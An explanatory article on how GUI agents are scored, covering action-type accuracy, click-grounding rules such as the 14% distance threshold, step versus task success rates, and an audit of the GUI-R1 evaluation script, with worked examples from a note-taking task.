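# How GUI agents are scored: action type, grounding and task success, and why text similarity misjudges them

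## What a GUI agent does and what can be scored

A graphical user interface (GUI) is the set of windows, icons, buttons and text boxes that most people use to operate a phone, browser or desktop computer. A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through the same interface by clicking, typing and scrolling, as a person would. The user states a goal, such as finding a flight or changing a setting, in ordinary language, and the agent works through the screens to reach it.

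Since long before AI agents existed, companies have used scripts that click buttons to test their apps and automate repetitive office work. These scripts work well while the workflow stays fixed, but somebody has to rewrite them when a layout changes. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines the newer agents by the large language model at their core, which plans and executes actions flexibly. It also contrasts GUI agents with agents that call an app's programming interface, which the app's makers may not expose. A GUI agent needs only the screen, so it can work with most software. However, a click returns only a new screen, and usually no error message appears when the agent has tapped the wrong icon. Evaluators therefore have to decide what counts as right, and they use several different criteria.

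### The loop

Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-TARS*, a paper on an agent of that name, write one attempt at a task as a sequence:

$$(\text{instruction}, (o_1, a_1), (o_2, a_2), \dots, (o_n, a_n))$$

Here $o_i$ is the observation at step $i$, a screenshot of the device, and $a_i$ is the action the agent takes. At each step the model receives the instruction, the earlier observations and actions, and the current screenshot, and outputs one action. The device executes that action and shows a new screen, which becomes the next observation. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished or runs out of steps. UI-TARS also writes a short "thought" before each action. To save space in its input, it keeps only the most recent screenshots but all of its earlier thoughts and actions.

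Some agents read the structure of the page instead of a screenshot. On the web this is the HTML code, and on a phone it is the accessibility tree, a list of on-screen elements that the system also offers to screen readers. Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, built an Android agent that works this way. Their screens held about 200 elements on average, so they kept only the elements with a text description and a few critical types such as switches and text fields. This filtering affects scoring because an icon with no visible label or hidden description drops off the list, so the agent can't choose it. An agent that works from screenshots can see the icon but has to work out its coordinates.

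### What an action consists of

An action has a type and usually an argument, which is whatever else the action needs. *FedGUI* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for training agents across many users' devices without pooling their data, uses 17 action types. Six work on every platform, six exist only on phones, and five exist only on the web and desktop. For scoring, sorting them by argument is more useful than sorting them by platform.

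| Argument | Action types |
|---|---|
| Screen position | CLICK, LONG_PRESS, DOUBLE_CLICK, RIGHT_CLICK, MOVETO |
| Text or app name | TYPE, OPEN_APP, COPY |
| Direction | SCROLL |
| Keys | HOTKEY |
| None | COMPLETE, IMPOSSIBLE, WAIT, NAVIGATE_BACK, NAVIGATE_HOME, PRESS_RECENT, PRESS_ENTER |

The model outputs its chosen action as a short line of text, with the action type in capitals followed by the argument. This format makes it easy to score the whole line as text, but doing so treats a position such as (540, 390) as a string of digits rather than a place on the screen.

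No standard list of actions exists, and the choice of list affects what counts as a mistake. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) maps five phone datasets onto eight types. One of these, PRESS, takes the button (back, home or enter) as its argument. If a recorded person pressed back and the agent pressed home, the agent chose the right type with the wrong argument. The 17-type scheme treats back and home as separate types, so the same action would count as the wrong type.

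Definitions of typing also vary. Wang and colleagues have the agent type into whichever field is active, so tapping the field and filling it in are two steps. Li and colleagues include the tap in the typing action, which then needs both a target and a text. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) also describes typing as needing both, whereas a click needs only a point. An average over steps therefore depends partly on how the dataset's makers divided behaviour into steps.

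### An example: saving a note

Take a phone screen 1080 pixels wide and 2400 pixels high, with positions counted from the top left corner. The task is "write a note reading Boston to Paris and save it". A person might do it like this:

| Step | Screen | Action type | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home screen | OPEN_APP | Notes |
| 2 | List of notes | CLICK | (540, 390), an unlabelled new-note icon |
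| 3 | Empty note, cursor ready | TYPE | Boston to Paris |
| 4 | Note with its text | CLICK | The Save button |
| 5 | Saved note | COMPLETE | None |

Each row is a step, which consists of one screen and the action taken on it. The five rows together make an episode, which is one whole attempt at a task. Wang and colleagues store each episode as the instruction, the sequence of screenshots and one action for each screenshot. Five steps is an ordinary length for a phone task. Li and colleagues' demonstrations average 5.5 steps, while those in GUI Odyssey, a dataset of tasks that cross between apps, average 15.3.

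Qu and colleagues give positions on a scale from 0 to 1000 on each axis instead of in pixels, which puts the new-note icon at (500, 162.5). An evaluator who forgot to convert these coordinates to pixels would measure a perfect click as about 231 pixels from its target.

Step 5, the closing action, does nothing to the phone, and a person would never perform it. Li and colleagues added one to the end of every episode in the AndroidControl dataset because their human annotators had not recorded any. The closing action can still decide whether an attempt succeeds. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese phone apps, counts an attempt as successful only if the agent meets the full task condition and ends with a Complete action. An agent therefore fails if it saves the note but keeps tapping until its steps run out, or if it declares completion without saving the note.

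### Recorded screens and running apps

In offline evaluation, the agent predicts actions on recorded screens without executing them. The evaluator shows the agent the list of notes and the recorded history so far, then compares its answer with the reference action, which is the action the person took. The evaluator then moves on to the next recorded screen, whatever the agent answered. In online evaluation, the agent acts in a running app, website or operating system, and its actions determine which screen comes next.

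Suppose that at step 2 the agent taps a search icon by mistake. Offline, that step counts as wrong, but the evaluator still shows the agent the empty note next, so it can get the other four of the five steps right. Online, the tap opens a search page. If the agent goes back and taps the right icon, it can save the note in seven steps, and the task counts as done. If it instead types "Boston to Paris" into the search box and never saves the note, the task counts as failed.

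*GUI-Libra* (2026) formally distinguishes offline matching from online success. Offline matching uses a fixed set of screens and credits only the action the person demonstrated on each. Online success depends on the screens the agent's own choices lead to, and on picking any valid action at each of them. An offline score can therefore be too low for an agent that takes another good route, and too high for one that cannot recover from its own errors.

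The recorded history also affects the score, since it contains a person's actions and none of the agent's reasoning. Qu and colleagues tested this by keeping the recorded screens and reference actions but putting the agent's own action and reasoning into the history wherever it had matched the reference action. The share of steps with both the action type and arguments right rose for all eight models they compared, by between 0.05 and 3.7 percentage points. A difference of a point or two between papers may therefore come from how the history was written.

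Researchers still use offline evaluation heavily because it takes few resources and is repeatable. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026), a paper on web agents, covers 3,820 steps offline in just one of its test sets, but its online evaluation runs 174 tasks on WebArena, a set of realistic websites built for testing. Each online task allows at most 25 steps, and the sites are reset before every run. Programs called checkers then inspect the outcome to determine whether each task succeeded.

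### Goals and spelled-out steps

Scores also depend on whether the instruction states only the goal (a high-level instruction) or describes the next step (a low-level instruction). AndroidControl contains both for every task. Annotators first wrote the goal, for example "Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am", and then typed a short description of each action before performing it, such as "add a new alarm" or "set the hours to 6".

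In the high-level version of the notes task, the agent gets the same sentence about Boston and Paris at every step. The low-level version would add an instruction for each step, such as "open the notes app" and then "tap the new-note icon". In Li and colleagues' low-level test, the agent sees both the goal and the current step. They imagined one model breaking the goal into steps and another carrying them out. "Tap the new-note icon" already gives the second model the action type and the target, so its job is mostly grounding, which means finding the place on the screen that an instruction refers to.

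Scores depend heavily on whether the instructions are low-level or high-level. On AndroidControl, Qu and colleagues found that a 72-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS got 95.05% of steps fully right with low-level instructions and 79.37% with high-level ones. A smaller general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from 85.05% to 61.40%. Most of the apparent skill at operating a phone in the low-level scores is skill at following directions. A paper that quotes an AndroidControl score without naming the setting omits a detail that changed these two models' scores by 15 to 25 points.

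Naming the setting may not be enough. *ScaleTrack* (2025) reports that earlier papers organised the input for the high-level test differently. Some described the agent's past actions in low-level language, which gives the agent a cleaner account of what has happened.

### Two meanings of "success rate"

The most common name for a headline score is "success rate", or SR, and it has at least two meanings. Wang and colleagues compute it over single actions: a step succeeds if the type is right and the position or text is close enough to the reference. They describe this as end-to-end accuracy, which invites misreading, because the unit is still one action on one recorded screen. In *MobileBench-OL* the same two letters refer to whole tasks in running apps. *MemU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long phone tasks, uses the task meaning too and gives the formula:

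$$SR = \frac{|C|}{N}$$

where $C$ is the set of completed tasks and $N$ is the number of tasks. An agent that misses the new-note icon and never recovers scores 80% on the notes episode by the step meaning and 0% by the task meaning.

Both meanings of "success rate" can appear in one paper. The abstract of Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, reports relative gains in "success rate" of up to 31.9% offline and 40.6% online, without distinguishing the two measures. Qu and colleagues use the term in a third way, for a score over whole recorded episodes. Most of the confusion would go away if papers used "step success rate", as *ScaleTrack* does, and "task success rate" for goals reached online.

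### Four questions

Underneath the competing names, evaluators ask four things about an agent's work.

- **Was it the right kind of action?** This applies to every step, and it is the only question for step 5 of the notes task.
- **Was it the right place?** This applies to the two clicks.
- **Was it the right text?** This applies to the app name in step 1 and the note itself in step 3.
- **Did the agent reach the goal?** This applies to the attempt as a whole.

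Scroll directions and keys need their own comparison, but they come from short lists and an evaluator can simply check whether they match.

An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If it opens a new note through a menu instead of the icon at (540, 390), its location doesn't match the recording, but it still saves the right note. An agent that types "Paris to Boston" takes the right type of action at every step, hits both targets and uses exactly the right words, but saves the wrong note because the words are in the wrong order.

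## Scoring the type of action

Action type accuracy is the share of steps on which the agent chose the same type of action as the recorded person. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *See, Think, Act*, a study of how agents handle on/off switches, call it the type match rate and define it as

$$\text{type accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of steps with } p_i = r_i}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps, $r_i$ is the type of the reference action at step $i$, and $p_i$ is the type the agent predicted. The score doesn't depend on the action's arguments, so if an agent taps the search icon at step 2 of the notes task, that step still counts as correct.

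### From the agent's output to a label

The formula requires each output to have a type already. A scoring script first finds the action in the agent's text (parsing), then matches the action's name to a type on a list shared with the reference data (mapping), and finally compares the agent's label with the reference label. Each stage can produce errors unrelated to the agent's choice.

Wang and colleagues read the action type from the first token of the output, which works when the output begins with a word such as CLICK. But they also prompt the agent for a section headed "Actions", so an agent could reasonably begin with that heading, and the script would have to remove it before looking for the type. If an agent writes out its reasoning first, a script that searches the whole text may pick up an action the agent considered and rejected. If the script finds no action, the step usually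 counts as wrong. This is fair in that no device could execute such an answer, but type accuracy then partly measures how well the agent follows a format.

Mapping is necessary because datasets name the same action differently. Wang and colleagues turn "press_enter" and "press_button" into HOTKEY, and they combine selecting text and then copying it into a single COPY. But their list of 17 types keeps PRESS_ENTER as a phone action, while their prompt for the agent leaves it out. If a recording kept the label PRESS_ENTER and the agent answered HOTKEY with the Enter key as its argument, the labels would differ even though both actions press the same key. Mapping can also inflate scores. Merging two types can never turn a match into a mismatch, so the same agent gets an equal or higher score with the shorter list.

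Scoring the action type means checking whether the agent's action matches the reference, but the reference may be wrong. In the benchmark built by Wu and colleagues, each test case shows a screen with a switch and an instruction to turn something on or off. The right action is a click if the switch is in the wrong position, and "completed" if it is already in the right one. Two AI models labelled the switch positions, and a manual check of 200 cases found that 91% of the labels were correct. A wrong label reverses the reference action, so a flawless agent would match only about 91% of the references. Four agents that the researchers trained on data labelled the same way matched about 96%. Even allowing for the small manual sample, these agents probably matched some references that were wrong.

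### What always clicking would score

Most recorded steps need a screen position, as clicks and long presses do. *GoClick* (Li, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that such steps make up 55.6% of AndroidControl and 57.8% of Android in the Wild, both collections of phone recordings, and 61.2% of GUIAct, which covers phones and the web. Long presses are uncommon in ordinary use, so a program that ignored the screen and always answered CLICK would get a type accuracy of roughly 50% or slightly more.

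This baseline changes how some published scores look. Wang and colleagues trained models on recordings from a single platform and tested them on AndroidControl, with these results in per cent:

| Training data | Type accuracy | Grounding accuracy | Step success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 72.53 | 29.14 | 40.21 |
| Web | 54.78 | 4.49 | 5.16 |
| Desktop | 53.57 | 6.46 | 10.17 |

The web-trained model's type accuracy is about three quarters of the phone-trained model's, but its step success is only about one eighth as high, and it would be useless on a phone. Its type accuracy of 54.78% is close to what a model would score by always clicking. This comparison is approximate because the test splits differ. Wang and colleagues used 100 episodes, while the *GoClick* test used 500 randomly chosen steps, which leaves a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

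The web-trained model's step success rate was 5.16%, which means that it missed most of the steps that call for COMPLETE, if the 100 test episodes were of ordinary length. COMPLETE has no argument, so such a step is fully correct whenever the action type is correct. AndroidControl has one of these steps per episode, or roughly one step in six. A model that recognised all of them would therefore have a step success rate of about 17%, even if it got all the other steps wrong.

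Agents built for phones can also score near the baseline. *UI-AGILE* (Lian, Wu et al., 2025) compares nine models on 7,708 AndroidControl steps with high-level instructions. Type accuracy ranges from 49.0% for OS-Atlas-4B to 80.1% for the paper's own larger model, and two other agents score 57.4% and 58.0%. These three low-scoring agents may be clicking blindly, but an agent can also reach 58% by getting many clicks wrong and many other actions right. Average type accuracy can't distinguish the two cases.

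### Recall for each type

Recall can. The recall for a type is the share of steps calling for that type on which the agent chose it. Averaging the recalls with equal weight for each of the $K$ types gives the macro average:

$$\text{recall}_k = \frac{\text{steps of type } k \text{ predicted as } k}{\text{steps of type } k}, \qquad \text{macro average} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{recall}_k$$

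An agent that always clicks gets the action type right on two of the five steps in the notes task, so its type accuracy is 40%. Its recall is 100% for CLICK and 0% for OPEN_APP, TYPE and COMPLETE, so its macro-average recall is 25%. If the test had eight action types, that average would be 12.5%, no matter how common clicks were.

A confusion table also shows which type the agent chose instead of the correct one. The results that Wu and colleagues report for two agents, before any extra training, can be arranged this way. Each row adds up to 100%.

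| Agent | Right action | Chose click | Chose completed | Chose something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | Click | 98.51 | 1.27 | 0.22 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | Completed | 64.10 | 35.80 | 0.10 |
| UI-TARS-7B | Click | 94.33 | 1.71 | 3.96 |
| UI-TARS-7B | Completed | 48.29 | 39.96 | 11.75 |

The two agents have almost the same type accuracy, 67.16% and 67.14%, and both are strongly biased towards clicking. When OS-Atlas-7B should stop, it nearly always stops or clicks. UI-TARS-7B does something else in more than a tenth of these cases, which suggests that it has a different fault.

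This benchmark contains equal numbers of both kinds of case, so type accuracy and the macro average coincide. Suppose instead that it had five clicks for every "completed", with the same recalls. OS-Atlas-7B would then have a type accuracy of

$$\frac{5 \times 98.51 + 1 \times 35.80}{6} \approx 88.1\%$$

while its macro average would stay at 67.16%. The agent would be just as bad at stopping, and the headline score would be 21 points higher.

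Macro averages are noisy when some action types are rare. If a test set contains only five IMPOSSIBLE steps, one answer changes the recall for that type by 20 points and an eight-type macro average by 2.5 points. Reports should therefore list the number of steps of each type next to its recall.

### Why rare types matter

Every task needs COMPLETE, but only once. Using it too early is especially harmful because the episode ends there, whereas an agent that opens the wrong page can often go back. If an agent wrongly declares the task complete on 3% of the steps where it should continue, this lowers its type accuracy by less than three points. But a 15-step task has 14 such steps, so if the errors are independent, the agent reaches the final step with probability $0.97^{14} \approx 0.65$, and about a third of its attempts end early.

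Agents sometimes stop too early on long tasks. *Bel* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples several actions from an agent and replaces its first choice when another looks clearly better. On GUI Odyssey, the mistake this method corrected most often was stopping too early.

Failing to stop can also do damage. In 28.67% of the cases where OS-Atlas-7B should have left a switch alone, its click would have landed on that switch and reversed the setting the user wanted. Wu and colleagues then trained agents to compare the switch's current position with the requested one. OS-Atlas-7B's recall for "completed" rose from 35.80% to 96.48%, and it succeeded at 11 of 20 tasks on a running emulated phone, up from 2. UI-TARS-7B's recall rose almost as much, from 39.96% to 96.53%, but it succeeded at only 8 of the tasks, up from 7. Twenty tasks is a small sample, but UI-TARS-7B's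 result suggests that better type choices may not carry over to whole tasks.

IMPOSSIBLE and WAIT matter for similar reasons. An agent that never answers IMPOSSIBLE will keep trying to do something the app can't do, and one that answers it too readily gives up on tasks it could finish. An agent that doesn't wait for a page to load may tap before a button appears and hit nothing or the wrong element. The reference labels for WAIT are also the least reliable, because whether a person had to wait depends on how fast the phone and network were that day, and a slow agent may find the page already loaded.

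### An audit of the GUI-R1 scoring script

GUI-R1 is a pair of GUI agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. Fan and colleagues used GUI-R1's released scoring script on six test sets and examined what it counts. They scored the two GUI-R1 agents and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the general-purpose model from which the smaller agent, GUI-R1-3B, was developed.

The script could not parse an action in 17% to 43% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers, depending on the test set. In most of these failures, the model had copied a piece of the prompt's template, "enum[...]", or had written its action with double quotation marks, which the script did not expect. The script failed to parse only one answer in total from the two GUI-R1 agents.

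An unreadable answer earned no credit for its type, but the script still scored the position or text it contained. It could therefore still count as right in the step success rate, which looks like a stricter test than action type. This happened with 486 of the 2,345 unreadable answers on scored steps.

This was possible because the script doesn't check the action's name when it calculates step success. A step counts as correct if the answer contains a point close enough to the reference point, whether the agent clicks there, hovers there or declares the task finished there. The omission also affects comparisons between methods. Under the script's rule, Fan and colleagues' method raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's step success rate by 12.1 percentage points. When they also required the right action name, the gain was 15.9 points.

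The script also leaves out every step whose reference action has neither a target nor an argument. Those actions are stopping, declaring the task impossible, waiting, going back or home, and pressing a key, and they made up 888 of the 9,431 steps in the evaluation. An agent could get all of them wrong without lowering its score on this measure.

Another rule removes a category of actions from the denominator when the agent gets none of them right. Suppose an agent fails all five scrolls and gets 90 of the other 95 steps right. Its score should be 90 out of 100, or 90%, but dropping the scrolls makes it 90 out of 95, or 94.7%. The rule had little effect in practice. Fan and colleagues found that it changed step success in only one case and moved type accuracy by less than a point.

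A good part of the apparent benefit of GUI-R1's training may be that the agent learned to write answers its own script could read. Averaged over the six test sets, GUI-R1-3B had a step success rate of 60.7%, against 46.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On the steps where Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answer was well formed, its rate was 58.5%. Those steps may have been easier than the rest, so the 58.5% is not directly comparable with GUI-R1-3B's 60.7%.

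### Deciding and aiming

Type accuracy is most useful alongside a separate score for position, because the two show whether an agent is choosing the wrong type of action or the wrong place on the screen. Lian and colleagues compare UI-R1-E and GUI-R1-3B, two agents trained by reinforcement learning, on AndroidControl with high-level instructions. UI-R1-E has the higher type accuracy (66.4% against 58.0%), but GUI-R1-3B has the higher grounding accuracy (56.2% against 37.8%) and step success (46.5% against 36.9%). A developer would therefore want to improve UI-R1-E's grounding and GUI-R1-3B's choice of action type. The step success comparison holds only if Lian and colleagues rescored GUI-R1-3B with their own definition, which requires the right type, rather than copying a figure from the script described above.

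When the instructions spell out each step, the same two agents reach type accuracies of 87.0% and 83.7%. Without that help, their accuracy drops by 21 to 26 points, which roughly measures how much trouble they have deciding what to do next.

High type accuracy doesn't show that any of the actions would have worked, and a mismatch doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake. At step 1 of the notes task, for example, the recorded person used OPEN_APP. An agent that taps the Notes icon on the home screen opens the same app but is marked wrong on type.

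## Scoring where the agent clicks

An agent that correctly decides to click can still click the wrong button. Grounding accuracy is the share of position-based actions, mostly clicks, whose predicted position counts as hitting the target. Researchers define a hit in several ways. Some definitions reject clicks that would have worked, and one used in several phone studies can accept a tap on a different button.

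### The matching rules

If the evaluator knows the edges of the target, the obvious test is whether the click at $(x, y)$ lands between them:

$$x_{\min} \le x \le x_{\max} \quad \text{and} \quad y_{\min} \le y \le y_{\max}$$

Li and colleagues, who built the small grounding model GoClick, count a click as correct if it lands inside a box around the target. This suits most buttons, which respond to a tap anywhere on them. But every target needs a box, which has to come from the page's code, a human annotator or a detection program, and a badly drawn box can cause correct clicks to be marked wrong.

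Sometimes the evaluator has only the point that the recorded person touched, $(x^*, y^*)$. The test is then whether the agent's point lies within a chosen distance $\tau$ of it:

$$\sqrt{(x - x^*)^2 + (y - y^*)^2} \le \tau$$

Scoring a tap by its distance from the reference point needs no bounding boxes, but it ignores the size and shape of the target. Suppose each saved note fills a row 1,000 pixels wide, and the person tapped a row near its left end, at x = 100. An agent that taps the middle of the same row, at x = 540, opens the same note, but its tap is 440 pixels from the reference point and fails under every threshold discussed below.

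Some models output a box instead of a point. The usual score for a predicted box $P$ and a target box $T$ is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap T)}{\text{area}(P \cup T)}$$

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. A common pass mark is 0.5, which is stricter than requiring the predicted box's centre to lie inside the target. A box that scores above 0.5 must have its centre inside the target, because otherwise at least half of the box would lie outside. But a box drawn tightly around a 96-by-96-pixel icon inside a 144-by-144-pixel button has an IoU of 9,216/20,736, or 0.44, so it fails even though a tap at its centre would press the button.

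Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they checked the data for *MAGNET*, their paper on an agent that remembers interface elements. They compared 787 boxes from a detection program with boxes on which two AI models had agreed. The average IoU was 0.55, and nearly a third of the pairs fell below 0.5. They found that most mismatches arose because the program had marked a whole clickable area and the AI models had marked just the icon inside it. IoU is useful for checking how exactly a model outlines an element, but it is a poor guide to whether a click would work.

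The evaluator can also avoid coordinates by giving the agent a numbered list of elements. If $\hat{e}$ is the agent's choice and $E$ is the set of acceptable elements, the choice is right when

$$\hat{e} \in E$$

Scoring by the chosen element requires a list of the elements on every screen and a decision about which are acceptable. It can credit more than one answer, which helps when two buttons do the same thing. Multimodal-Mind2Web, a benchmark of recorded web tasks, uses a measure of this kind called element accuracy. *SpiritSight Agent* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as comparing the chosen element with all the acceptable ones. For agents that work from screenshots, the paper treats element accuracy as equivalent to whether the click lands inside the target's box.

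An agent that sees only a screenshot can still choose from a list if a program first draws numbered tags on the image, a method called Set-of-Marks. It then picks one of a few dozen numbers rather than one of millions of pixels. When Li and colleagues added such tags to AndroidControl screens, the click accuracy of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, rose from 14.0% to 48.3% because the task was easier. However, Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit point out that the result depends strongly on how well the model reads the tags, and if the program leaves the target untagged, the agent has no correct option.

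### The 14% rule

For phone recordings, several papers take their distance threshold from Android in the Wild, a dataset published in 2023. As Huang and colleagues restate its rule, two taps match if they are within a "14% screen distance" of each other, or if both fall in the same detected box after the evaluator enlarges it to 240% of its total size.

Enlarging the box to 240% could mean scaling each side or scaling the area. For a square icon 96 pixels wide, the enlarged box would be about 230 pixels wide in the first case and about 149 in the second. Either box can overlap a neighbouring icon.

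The phrase "14% screen distance" also leaves unclear what the 14% is a percentage of. In *FedGUI*, Wang and colleagues use 14% of the screen's diagonal. Sun and colleagues require a "relative distance" below 14% without specifying the length it is relative to. Neither description includes the alternative of counting a click as correct if it lands in the same box, which would have accepted the tap in the middle of the wide row.

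These readings differ a great deal. The notes task uses a screen of 1080 by 2400 pixels, or 2,592,000 pixels in all. If the threshold is 14% of the width, it is 151.2 pixels, and the share of the screen within that distance of the reference point is

$$\frac{\pi \times 151.2^2}{2{,}592{,}000} \approx 2.77\%$$

In normalised coordinates, each position is divided by the length of its own side, so that both axes run from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.14 then means 151.2 pixels across but 336 pixels up or down, and the accepted area is an ellipse:

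$$\frac{\pi \times 151.2 \times 336}{2{,}592{,}000} = \pi \times 0.14^2 \approx 6.16\%$$

The diagonal is $\sqrt{1080^2 + 2400^2} \approx 2631.8$ pixels, and 14% of it is about 368.5 pixels:

$$\frac{\pi \times 368.5^2}{2{,}592{,}000} \approx 16.45\%$$

The diagonal reading therefore accepts almost six times as much of the screen as the width reading. A 96-pixel icon fills 0.36% of the screen, so the diagonal reading's circle, centred on the icon, has about 46 times the icon's area.

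Many wrong buttons fit inside that circle. In step 2 of the notes task, the right click is on the new-note icon at (540, 390). Suppose another icon sits beside it, the first saved note lies below it, and a search icon is further along the toolbar:

| Wrong tap | Distance from target | 14% of width | 14% normalised | 14% of diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring icon, (680, 390) | 140 pixels | Pass | Pass | Pass |
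| First saved note, (540, 690) | 300 pixels | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Search icon, (890, 390) | 350 pixels | Fail | Fail | Pass |

All three taps open something other than a new note and would fail if the evaluator required them to land inside the icon's bounding box. Under the diagonal rule they count as fully correct steps, because a click's only argument is its position. A smaller threshold would catch more of these errors but also fail more good taps on wide rows, so no single distance suits both rows and icons.

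The size of the circle also raises the score an agent could get by luck. If taps and targets were both spread evenly over this screen, about 13% of random taps would pass under the diagonal rule. The figure is below 16.45% because the edge of the screen cuts off part of the circle around some targets. The web-trained and desktop-trained models in *FedGUI* scored lower than that on AndroidControl, at 4.49% and 6.46%. Scores this low suggest a more systematic problem than poor aim. For instance, the models may have given positions on the wrong scale, or often given no position at all.

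Li and colleagues also use AndroidControl, but they check whether the click falls inside the target's box. You therefore can't compare their click accuracy with the grounding accuracy in *FedGUI*.

### Which steps go into the average

Grounding accuracy also depends on what the evaluator divides by. Suppose a test has 100 steps that call for a click. The agent clicks in 60 of them, hitting the target 54 times, and does something else in the other 40. Its grounding accuracy is 54% over all 100 steps, but 90% over the 60 steps where it chose the right type of action.

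Both figures are useful. The 90% measures how accurately the agent clicks once it has decided to click, and the 54% measures how often it hits the target when a click is needed. But the 90% is a bad basis for ranking agents, since each agent is scored on a different set of steps. An agent that clicks only when the target is easy to find will score well. In their study of on/off switches, Wu and colleagues avoid this by dividing by every case that calls for a click. Wang and colleagues define a successful grounding attempt but don't state which steps they divide by.

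Step success is often higher than grounding accuracy, even though it also requires the right action type. The phone-trained model in *FedGUI* has a step success of 40.21% and a grounding accuracy of 29.14%. Sun and colleagues report 66.64% and 62.18% for an agent called Atlas-Pro-7B on AITZ, another set of phone recordings.

This happens because step success also covers typing, scrolling, going back and stopping. If $q$ is the share of steps that need a position, $g$ is the share of those steps that are fully right, and $m$ is the share of all other steps that are fully right, then

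$$\text{step success} = qg + (1 - q)m$$

The step success rate is a weighted average of $g$ and $m$, so it exceeds $g$ whenever the agent does better on the steps that need no position. An agent that misses one of the two clicks in the notes task and gets everything else right has a grounding accuracy of 50% but a step success rate of 80%.

The formula can also be run backwards. If $q$ is 0.556, as on AndroidControl, and every hit by the phone-trained model also had the right action type, its results imply that

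$$m = \frac{40.21 - 0.556 \times 29.14}{0.444} \approx 54\%$$

The model missed seven in ten click targets, even though any click within a circle covering a sixth of the screen counted as correct. It got roughly half of the other steps right, so its step success rate does not reflect most of its weakness at clicking.

### Tests of grounding alone

Dedicated grounding tests give the model an element to find, so it doesn't have to decide what to do next. ScreenSpot, released in 2024, has 1,272 samples from phones, desktops and websites. Each has a screenshot, a short description of one element and that element's box, and the model passes if its point lands in the box. ScreenSpot scores text elements separately from icons, which are usually harder to find. On phone screens, the larger version of GoClick found 88.6% of the text elements and 70.3% of the icons.

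Small targets are even harder to hit when a model works from a reduced image. To compare model designs, Li and colleagues shrank every screenshot to 768 by 768 pixels. This shrinks a 24-pixel square icon on a 1920-by-1080 desktop screen to about 10 pixels wide and 17 high. They judged that text and icons were still recognisable at this size, but an error of a few pixels is enough to miss the icon.

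Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) considered ScreenSpot nearly saturated. They objected that ScreenSpot-Pro, a later version, covered few kinds of application, and that the instructions in existing tests were too direct. Their benchmark, *MMBench-GUI*, covers six kinds of device and operating system. It includes 1,787 items with "basic" instructions, which describe how an element looks and where it is, and as many with "advanced" ones, which describe only what it is for. A basic instruction might mention a magnifying glass in a white circle, while an advanced one might ask to find the latest posts.

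The wording of the instructions made a large difference. The best model tested, UI-TARS-72B-DPO, found 78.60% of Windows targets with basic instructions and 51.84% with advanced ones. On Android, its score fell from 92.98% to 80.00%. These tests therefore partly measure whether a model can work out which element an instruction refers to, before it locates that element.

The choice of test can even reverse the ranking of models. FuncPred, one of the tests that Li and colleagues used, describes each element by its function. The table puts its results beside those for ScreenSpot and MMBench-GUI, in per cent:

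| Model | ScreenSpot | FuncPred | MMBench-GUI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8 | 9.8 | 2.87 |
| UGround | 74.8 | 48.8 | 65.68 |
| OS-Atlas | 82.5 | 52.1 | 41.42 |
| Aguvis | 83.8 | 52.0 | 45.66 |

UGround is the weakest of the three specialised models on ScreenSpot but by far the strongest on MMBench-GUI. The two papers may have tested different releases of the same models, which could explain some of the gap. These models all date from 2024, so the table shows how much the tests differ, not how accurately current models click.

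Training data can distort the ranking too. GoClick's larger version scored 69.5% on FuncPred, far ahead of Aguvis, but trailed Aguvis on ScreenSpot, 78.5% to 83.8%. FuncPred is the test portion of the AutoGUI dataset, which also supplied about 604,000 of GoClick's training samples. Some of GoClick's lead on FuncPred probably comes from training on many descriptions written in the same style.

A high grounding score is also a poor guide to whether an agent will pick the right element during a task. Huang and colleagues tested the smallest version of their SpiritSight agent on 3,700 elements, each identified by its text or an icon caption, and it hit 96.1% of them. On Multimodal-Mind2Web, where the agent had to decide for itself which element the task required, a version of the same size chose correctly on only 42.4% to 51.7% of steps, depending on how unfamiliar the websites were.

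### From better aim to finished tasks

Whether better grounding leads to more finished tasks is a separate question, and *MMBench-GUI* has some of the most direct evidence. Wang and colleagues ran agents on 719 tasks, each within a single app or website, with at most 50 steps per task. GPT-4o working alone completed 9.35% of them. When it planned the actions but left the aiming to UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a smaller model trained for interfaces, it completed 26.60%, or 2.8 times as many. (The paper's discussion gives GPT-4o's own success rate as 6.13%, but in the results table that figure is a separate score for efficiency.)

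They also replaced the planner while keeping the same grounding model. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 23.02% of the tasks when it did both the planning and the grounding, and handing the planning to GPT-4o raised success by a factor of only 1.15. They concluded that grounding was the main bottleneck.

However, the two changes were not of similar size. GPT-4o had a grounding score of only 2.87% and its partner scored 64.32%, whereas both planners could plan reasonably well. The experiment shows that an agent with almost no ability to aim benefits greatly from help, but it doesn't show that grounding limits agents in general.

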